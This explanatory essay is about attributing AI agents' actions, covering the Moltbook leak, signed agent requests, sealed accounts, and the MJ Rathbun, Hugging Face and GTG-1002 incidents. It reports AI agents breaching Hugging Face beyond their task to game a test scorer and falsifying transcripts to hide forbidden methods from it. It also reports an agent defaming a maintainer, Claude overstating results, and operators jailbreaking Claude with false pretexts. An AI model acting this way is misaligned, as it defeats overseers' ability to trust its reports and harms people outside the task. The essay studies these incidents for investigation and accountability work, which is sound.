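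### When everyone can read the keys

On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched, researchers at Wiz told its maintainer that the site's database was open to the public. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code, which any visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. Such a key is normally harmless because access rules limit the data it can reach, but Moltbook had not set those rules. The researchers could read 1.5 million agents' API keys, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

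The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently. The 404 Media investigation mentioned earlier, *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, covered this flaw. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media itself checked the database and confirmed that it contained the keys.

Moltbook cannot distinguish a post sent with a copied key from one sent by the real agent. The researchers could also rewrite existing posts without any agent's key, and they changed one as a test. A reader might therefore have seen a stranger's words under an agent's name, even if the agent had written the original post.

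Moltbook secured the agents' keys at 23:29 UTC on 31 January and blocked the rewriting of posts at 00:44 the next morning. Anyone who had already copied a key could presumably have kept using it until Moltbook replaced all the keys during the shutdown that followed. The account name is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a post in the site's first days, although Wiz doesn't report that anyone else exploited the flaw.

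Some of the leaked private messages contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. A thief could have used those keys to run an agent on the victim's account, which could also mislead investigators about who controlled the agent.

The average of 88 agents per owner, mentioned earlier, comes from the same database. The typical owner probably had far fewer, because Moltbook put no limit on registrations. Weidener and colleagues note that a researcher showed one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If a single script had created 500,000 of the 1.5 million agents, the rest would average 59 per owner.

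Wiz concludes that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners supports the claim about fleets, but it doesn't show how often owners told their agents what to post.

### Signing each request

An API key is a shared secret. The agent sends it with every request and the site has to be able to recognise it, so a leak at either end can let a stranger pose as the agent. A digital signature lets the agent prove that it holds a secret without sending it:

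1. The operator's software creates two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays with the agent, and the operator publishes the public key at a web address.
2. Before each request, the agent chooses which parts of it to sign, such as the forum's domain name, the address of the public key and an expiry time. It uses the private key to compute a signature from those parts.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of the signed parts and the address of the public key.
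4. The forum fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed a signed part or used a different private key.

The forum never has the private key, so a thief who read its whole database still couldn't sign as tallow_9.

The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) sets out how to sign parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts it for bots and agents in a protocol known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, and Major works at Google.

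#### What the signature covers

A signature proves nothing about the parts of a request that it doesn't cover. Under the draft protocol, an agent may sign little more than the forum's domain name and the address of the agent's key. Anyone who obtains a copy of that signature can attach it to a different request to the same forum until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

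Suppose that at 09:00 tallow_9 signs a request to read the latest threads, and an employee at a company that relays the forum's traffic copies the signature. At 15:00 the employee could attach it to a post accusing Mara. If the forum relied on the signature alone, it would accept the post as tallow_9's.

To prevent this, the agent can also sign the type of request, the page address and a digest of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The draft makes all three optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A forum that wants evidence of who posted what should require them.

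Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It shows that somebody with the private key signed the request. The operator could use the same key to sign a post typed by hand, so the signature doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the words.

The key that signs an agent's requests often belongs to a company that runs agents for many customers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some of its agent's requests as agent.bot.goog. The signature distinguishes Google's agent from an impostor but doesn't identify the customer who was using it. An operator who runs OpenClaw on a rented server could instead publish a key on their own domain, and the domain's registration records might lead to them.

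#### How far the standard has got

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page set April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specifications for approval, but the group missed that date. Meunier and Major's document became an official working draft only on 1 September and could still change.

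The charter does not cover the identity of the agent's user or methods for spotting bots that don't take part. It also excludes interfaces meant only for software, such as the one Moltbook's agents use to post, though Moltbook could still use the same kind of signature.

Companies have begun to use the draft anyway, on a small scale. Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses, while it tests signing. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on findings by the security firm DataDome, that Meta began signing a small share of requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, the company already checks signatures for the websites it protects and lets each site decide whether to admit an agent.

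### Identifying the customer and recording permission

When thousands of people use one company's agent, a website may be able to identify only the company. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a loss of visibility, because the agent service stands between the site and the user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, such as an account number, and is normally hard to reverse.

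If tallow_9 ran on such a service, Mara's forum could block its user without blocking the service's other customers. If the service could match the code to an account, the police could ask it for the account holder's name instead of planting markers and searching for them. Rijo also reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggested giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, so that people dealing with it could look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed ways to tie an agent to the legal identity of a person or company. The IETF's more modest *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would have each signing agent publish a card with its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card would need independent checks, because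 a dishonest operator could sign a false description.

#### What a delegation record would show

A delegation record is a signed statement of what a person allows an agent to do. Suppose tallow_9's operator signs a record that lets the agent's key post about cycling events until 30 June. The forum checks the operator's signature on the record and the agent's signature on the post. If both are valid, the forum has evidence that the operator authorised the agent, and that the accusation against Mara went beyond what the record allows.

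That still doesn't show whether the operator asked for the accusation. An operator could sign a narrow permission for the forum to see and privately give the agent a different instruction. If the operator had to sign each post before it went out, a signature on the accusation would be strong evidence that they approved it, but having to sign every post would remove much of the point of having an agent.

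Web Bot Auth doesn't include delegation. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice's agent, which uses another company's browser to visit a site. Both the agent and the browser sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

Other groups are working on the missing part. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records a presentation of Model Context Protocol Identity, a proposed framework for agents' identity, delegation and accountability. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The agenda for a July meeting of the IETF (2026) included talks on gaps in agent authorisation.

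OAuth is an established system for delegating access, which lets one program use an account on another service. Its permissions can be broad, such as permission to read and post. Flashbots (2024), a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a way to narrow them. On 3 October 2024 the digital-art project Azuki let a well-known fan post from the X account of its character Bobu. The OAuth permission did not limit the number of posts, but a program in a sealed environment controlled access and allowed the fan only one.

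### An account that no person can use

Later that month, the AI company Nous Research and a Flashbots project called Teleport used the same kind of hardware to try to shut people out of an account completely. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the result, an agent on X named TEE_HEE. Ecosyste.ms' *tee-he-he/err_err_ttyl* (2024) dates the agent's code repository to 29 October 2024.

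The developers wanted to solve a problem with agents such as Truth Terminal. The operator of such an agent can post from its account by hand, so followers have no way to check whether the posts faithfully relay the model's words.

TEE_HEE ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the processor protects from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrator. The developers gave the sealed program the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program then:

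- checked that the email account had no recovery options, and gave it a new password
- changed the X password and made the email account the X account's contact address
- removed phone numbers and connected apps from the X account, and ended every open session
- obtained an OAuth token, with which the agent posted every 30 minutes.

The new passwords never left the sealed area during the experiment's first week, so the developers couldn't log in.

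#### Checking the seal

The processor can produce an attestation, a signed report on what is running in the sealed area. TEE_HEE's attestation had four main parts: a hash of the software and its starting settings, the name of the X account, the state of the hardware, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the chip.

A sceptical follower should first read the published source code to confirm that it changes the passwords and never reveals them early. The follower then builds the software from that code and compares its hash with the one in the attestation. If the hashes match and Intel's signatures are valid, the machine was running the published program. The account name matters because the program requests the attestation only after it has changed the password.

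This is much stronger evidence than a promise not to interfere, but it takes far more work to check than a name on a profile. Nous Research's post still has "TODO" in place of links to some of the software that a follower needs.

#### What a person could still do

People wrote TEE_HEE's code and decided how it should behave. If tallow_9's operator sealed the agent with "accuse Mara on Thursday" in its instructions, the attestation would be valid, but the accusation would still be the operator's idea. A sealed account, like a very fast reply, rules out some new instructions but none given in advance. The operator could also send the agent a public message, as any stranger could, and hope that it obeyed.

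The language model also ran outside the sealed environment. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and the developers acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to do so faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company hosting the model, could in principle have replaced a reply with their own text. The agent would have posted that text, and the attestation would have looked the same.

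A developer who can update the software may be able to regain access. TEE_HEE's virtual machine had no administrator login, and changing the software image would have changed its hash. A follower of another agent would need to check whether the approved program can download new code or instructions, because these could change the agent's behaviour without changing the hash. TEE_HEE's developers could still switch off its only machine, so they had some control over when it posted.

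The seal on the account was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program released the passwords to the developers so that they could recover the account. The original attestation is therefore no evidence of who wrote any post after that. X and the email provider could presumably access the accounts throughout, and the processor could not prevent this.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge Intel attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so an operator can more easily fake an attestation from a server at home than from one in somebody else's data centre.

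Without such an attestation, outsiders can't rule out that a person is using the account. But Nous Research goes too far in concluding that an agent without one is "just a sophisticated puppet", because most operators who leave their agents alone have never tried to prove that they do.

### Stolen keys

A signature can incriminate the wrong person if somebody steals the private key. The owner can remove the matching public key from its published address, but websites may keep using a stored copy, for up to a day in the draft's example. If a forum fetched the key at 09:00 and the owner removed it at 10:00, a thief could keep signing as tallow_9 on that forum for another 23 hours. Short expiry times stop people from reusing old signatures, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

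A shared key makes it hard to tell who signed a request, even if nobody has stole the key. If forty employees can use their company's key, a valid signature narrows the possible signers to forty people at best. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each agent, so that a signature at least shows which agent's key somebody used. Sealed hardware can sign requests without releasing the key. This prevents a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the agent may still be able to make the hardware sign requests.

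These precautions make a signature better evidence, but an investigator should still ask who could use the key when the post went out.

### Operators who don't register

Somebody who plans to defame Mara has little reason to sign anything. Even well-known companies may not identify their agents. Srinivasan (2026) writes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that Amazon's main complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity is that the Comet browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome.

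Meunier and Major accept this limit. Their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents, and they say an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and start again at another.

A website can give agents a reason to sign their posts. Mara's forum could let signed agents post freely and hold unsigned posts for review, or restrict any agent whose address is less than a month old. This would make it harder for tallow_9's operator to keep starting again. But people don't sign their posts either, so an agent that passes as a person would face only the checks that people face. A forum would have to verify its human members too to close that gap, and many of them would object.

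### Anonymity

Some people have good reasons to run an agent anonymously. An employee might use one to publish complaints about workplace safety, for example. A key tied to one person would let websites recognise that person everywhere the agent went. Meunier and Major therefore recommend keys that represent a role or a company, and suggest that agents meant to stay anonymous should not use their protocol.

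The IETF is considering another approach, anonymous bot authentication. For 22 July, the working group scheduled 40 minutes on a draft proposing it, the same as for Meunier and Major's protocol (IETF, 2026).

Collecting names also creates a record that can be stolen. The owners of agents on Moltbook expected their email addresses to stay private, but the breach exposed them along with the agents' keys. If a forum stores only a code for each user, a breach of the forum exposes less, provided that the agent service keeps the names safe and releases them only for a good reason. The service could also give each website a different code for the same user, so that sites couldn't combine their records. But if Mara's forum then banned tallow_9's operator, the next forum wouldn't recognise them.

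## Investigations of real incidents

None of the agents in the three cases below had an identity that its victims could check. After an agent attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, he and his readers investigated using public traces. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, two companies compared their private records. In the GTG-1002 case, the model vendor Anthropic named a culprit but published little of its evidence.

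### MJ Rathbun: working from public traces

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. MJ Rathbun then published a 1,100-word post on its blog attacking him. In a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh followed the evidence as it came in.

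| Date (2026) | What was known |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Shambaugh's first post was out. Willison (2026) noted signs that the agent ran on OpenClaw, including crustacean emoji on its profile. |
| About 13 February | Nobody had claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked for statistics on its activity. |
| The following week | Shambaugh published a record of the activity. There was still no sign of the operator. |
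| By 20 February | An anonymous person had claimed to be the operator and published the agent's SOUL.md. |

#### The 59-hour record

In his second post, Shambaugh considered whether somebody had told the agent to attack him, in a prompt or a standing rule, or whether it had decided to do so by itself. A reader, Robert Lehmann, then showed him how to compile the account's public activity. According to that record, the account acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

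This structural evidence makes it very unlikely that one person did all the work by hand. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because 51 of the 59 hours came after it. A person could have supervised the agent for the first eight hours, ordered the attack, and then stopped supervising. A one-line instruction would leave the same pattern, and Shambaugh acknowledges in the fourth post that the operator could have sent one at any point.

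He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone, but he didn't rely on the result. Much of the activity was a response to other people, so he thought the plot mainly reflected when GitHub users in the United States were active.

The agent's speed is better evidence of who composed the attack. According to Shambaugh, it did its research and published back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. But a person could still have ordered the attack, since a short instruction takes only seconds to type.

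#### Arguments from the text

Shambaugh found strong signs of AI writing in the attack, such as dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and an unvarying tone. The attack also contained obviously false claims of the kind that language models make up. The operator's later post had spelling mistakes and a distinct voice, and it tended to wander. Because that post used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, he infers that somebody wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

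This evidence supports the view that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the later statement, but it doesn't show who wanted the attack written. The apostrophes are the weakest evidence because software can change punctuation.

Shambaugh also drew on the agent's conduct. It later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who was trolling. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests to him that nobody was supervising the blog. One of his readers argued instead that a person must have been involved, because the text of the attack was too different from the agent's other posts.

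#### The operator's account

The anonymous operator described MJ Rathbun as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Much of the account relies on the operator's own statements.

| Claim | Published support |
|---|---|
| The writer operates the agent | The writer was able to publish on the agent's blog |
| The agent ran on OpenClaw | Earlier public signs pointed the same way |
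| It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts | None |
| It switched between models from several vendors | None |
| SOUL.md read as published | The agent posted a matching copy that lacked the last several lines |
| The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words | None |
| The operator neither ordered nor reviewed the attack | None, apart from a confused comment by the agent |

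Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh had proposed a sensible test of ownership: a claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts. Shambaugh mentions no such key in his fourth post, but a statement on the agent's blog gives similar assurance. Either kind of post would show that the writer had access to the account on the day it was posted, but not who had access on the night of the attack.

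The two copies of SOUL.md are not independent evidence, because the same person controlled the agent and could have supplied both. The operator could also have followed Shambaugh's second post, which had already described a hypothetical agent set up as a "scientific coding specialist" that improved open-source code and wrote about its experience. The operator's description was very similar, but that may only mean that Shambaugh guessed well, since the agent's public work already suggested such a setup.

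In the crucial denial, between two sentences that begin "I did not", the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", but even a clear denial would be weak evidence. If every operator who hadn't ordered the attack would deny ordering it, and nine in ten who had would also deny it, a denial has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The admission to running the agent is more credible because it exposes the operator to blame.

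MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and called it a "scientific programming God". Only the changes from OpenClaw's default file can be evidence about this operator. The agent may have made some of those changes itself, because the default file invites agents to edit it. Shambaugh attributes the misspelled lines to a person and finds that many others resemble AI writing. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh had requested a dated history of the file, which might have shown when they did, but he had only logs of the agent's actions on GitHub.

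The agent's statements are of little use as evidence of who controlled it. It wrote on GitHub that its operator's instruction not to waste effort arguing came only after the attack, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on the comment, yet he listed it in his fourth post as evidence that the agent acted alone. Readers reported that people had been posting prompt injections on the agent's GitHub pages, so its later statements could reflect what strangers had written there.

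#### How likely was an order?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The last estimate looks reasonable, but one of his reasons for considering that possibility is a misreading. He cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots. This appears to be Li's study, in which 54.8 per cent of scored agents posted at irregular times.

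The split between 75 and 20 per cent is much less certain. It depends on motive, conduct and the operator's denial, and nobody has measured how often directed and undirected agents behave in these ways. After *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the case, a reader replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The reader was right that the agent's autonomy remains unproved. The operator's six-day delay, anonymity and half-hearted apology also leave considerable doubt.

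If the operator did rotate between vendors, no single vendor would have the agent's full history, though one of them would have received the prompts from the session that produced the attack. The posts also did not include the operator's name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped.

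### Hugging Face: two investigations that met

In the Hugging Face case, investigators identified the operator, OpenAI, within days. OpenAI did not at first realise that its own agents were responsible.

| Date (2026) | What was known |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It named no operator and did not know which model the agents used. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. |
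| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in one of its own evaluations. It saw no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and outside researchers published their own investigation. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data, so it ran a downloadable model on its own computers. It reconstructed a timeline from the events and concluded that the intruders' framework seemed to be built on software for security research.

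The company could not identify the model, and suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because a vendor was testing its own models with some of their safeguards switched off.

#### How the companies made the link

According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation, the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same storage account.

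The matching credentials alone could have been a coincidence. The agents had found some credentials on the open internet, where another attacker could have found them too, and according to OpenAI's report, the match showed only that a single incident was possible. An unrelated intruder is much less likely to have used the same storage account and left traces of the same OpenAI server. All three matches are structural evidence, so nobody had to judge the agents' writing style.

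Each company had collected its evidence separately. The disclosure of 16 July mentions neither the server nor the storage account, so outsiders could not have used it to make the link.

OpenAI could have understood sooner what its agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, its staff traced suspicious internal activity to the same kind of evaluation and advised there was no need to stop it. An operator's failure to recognise its own agents is therefore poor evidence that they belong to someone else.

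When OpenAI came forward, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model as the models involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its August report calls the second model an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The outside researchers attributed about 95 per cent of the agents involved to this prototype and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

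#### What the agents were trying to do

Knowing who ran the agents did not show whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He said this on the day OpenAI came forward, five weeks before the detailed evidence appeared.

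That evidence comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on a message board they had improvised without permission.

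OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. The instructions required them to use one specified weakness in each task. The researchers found no instruction from a person to attack Hugging Face, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task. In the terms used here, the intrusion was self-initiated.

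That label fits the group better than it fits each member. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and some agents gave others assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. An agent that carried out such an assignment was following an instruction from another agent, not from a person. As with OpenClaw's subagents, an investigator has to trace the instruction back to its source.

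Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored the test worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't produce a solution, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Early accounts had suggested that the agents wanted to steal test answers, which Fortune (2026) reported they were looking for in Hugging Face's datasets.

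The agents' messages and reasoning support this reading, and so does the fact that they already knew how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They had worked this out days before the attack but held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by a forbidden route. They therefore needed information about the scorer much more than they needed answers.

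One coordinator's behaviour suggests the same thing. It told other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

Reasoning text can be misleading, as the section on the operator's machine explained, but here the researchers could compare it with messages and actions. The agents also seemed not to expect the scorer to see their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise their aims in it. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to a published account of the incident also toned down its wording about answer keys.

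#### Records that the agents could falsify

The researchers had a new reason to distrust the transcripts because the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The agents did this to hide forbidden methods from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the faked entries were small, obvious tests. The researchers found no sign of large-scale falsification, but acknowledge that they might not be able to see successful tampering.

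To check for missing records, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This kind of comparison would also reveal an agent whose messages did not match its transcript.

Names on the board were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. But nothing tied the first use of a name to a particular agent, and at least one agent seems to have accepted a signature without checking it. The researchers could identify authors more reliably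 because they could trace messages to transcripts.

With more complete records, they also corrected their reading of the messages' content. They had first taken "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

The researchers had so much material that they had to use AI for much of the analysis, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule it out.

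OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access investigators get after transport accidents.

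The finding that nobody ordered the attack therefore depends on transcripts from the company that would have been most embarrassed by such an order. There is little reason to suspect an order, since the transcripts show how the plan developed from one message to the next. A smaller puzzle is why many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

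### GTG-1002: a vendor names a state

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It investigated for about ten days, closed accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It said it had high confidence in the attribution.

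According to Anthropic's public report, the operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work.

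The report does not name the victims or give indicators of compromise, the network addresses and similar traces that other organisations could compare with their own logs. It also does not explain what linked the accounts to China or to a government.

Anthropic's position as a vendor therefore supports some of its claims better than others. Anthropic could see that Claude was involved and could read the operators' prompts, so it had direct evidence that people chose the targets. The large share of the work that Claude did is not evidence against human direction, because someone who chooses a target and leaves the rest to an agent has still directed the attack.

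An account is much weaker evidence of whether its users work for a state, since it may be stolen or registered under a false name. An investigator would normally need further evidence, such as servers or tools that the same group had used in earlier operations. Anthropic may have had such evidence but did not publish it.

Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected to the lack of indicators of compromise. Without them, outsiders could not test the attribution or search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic also first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake shows why readers wanted evidence they could check, although it has no bearing on who the operators were.

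The objection that a state's hackers would be foolish to use an American service that keeps their prompts should lower confidence only a little. The hackers may have preferred Claude because it was better at the work, and people who use false accounts may not mind losing them.

There are good reasons for Anthropic to keep some evidence private. Publishing the traces that gave a group away would help it avoid detection next time, and victims may not want to be named. A vendor can also share more with governments and affected organisations than with the public. But these reasons don't give outsiders any further grounds to believe that the group worked for China. Outsiders would have stronger grounds if a victim or another security company with its own records confirmed the claim.

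### Planted evidence

GTG-1002's operators falsely told Claude that they worked for a security firm to get past its safeguards. An investigator who had only the prompts might have believed this and looked for such a firm. Operators who wanted to mislead investigators could go further and write prompts in another country's language, rent servers there and work during its office hours, a disguise that investigators call a false flag.

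The possibility of a false flag limits how much even a very specific clue can prove. Suppose that a distinctive server name turns up in 90 per cent of the cases where a suspect is guilty, and by chance in only 0.1 per cent of the cases where they are innocent. Its likelihood ratio is 900. Now suppose that in another 2 per cent of the innocent cases, somebody has planted the name to frame the suspect. The ratio falls to

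0.90 / (0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 43

A clue even less likely to occur by chance would hardly help. If the chance were one in a million, the ratio would rise only to 45, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that someone planted the clue.

A second clue helps much more if it is somewhere that the person planting the first one probably couldn't reach. Suppose it also turns up in 90 per cent of guilty cases, independently of the first, and that only one framer in ten could fake both. Ignoring coincidences, the two together have a ratio of

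(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 400

This is why the match between Hugging Face's and OpenAI's findings is so convincing. An outsider trying to frame OpenAI might have left the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's systems, but would also have had to create the activity that OpenAI found on its own network. OpenAI then accepted responsibility, although it had strong reasons to look for another explanation.

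The evidence about MJ Rathbun is easier to fake. One person could have written the operator's statement, edited SOUL.md, told the agent to publish a matching copy and had it apologise, so the agreement between these pieces does little to show that they are genuine. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator's post, including the file, may be made up.

An altered transcript doesn't prove that an AI agent's operator has something to hide, because the agent may have altered it without being asked. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation falsified records this way, to deceive a scoring program rather than a detective. Investigators therefore can't assume, as they usually do with human crimes, that a person planted any false evidence. False evidence can also arise by accident, as when Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had invented, a mistake it later admitted.

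In all three cases, the public depended on records that an interested party chose to release. MJ Rathbun's operator published a persona file but no session transcripts. OpenAI let outsiders read transcripts on its own terms, and Anthropic kept its account data private. The finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face has the best support, because Hugging Face had its own records to compare with OpenAI's. No outsider has been able to make such a comparison for MJ Rathbun's instructions or GTG-1002's link to China.
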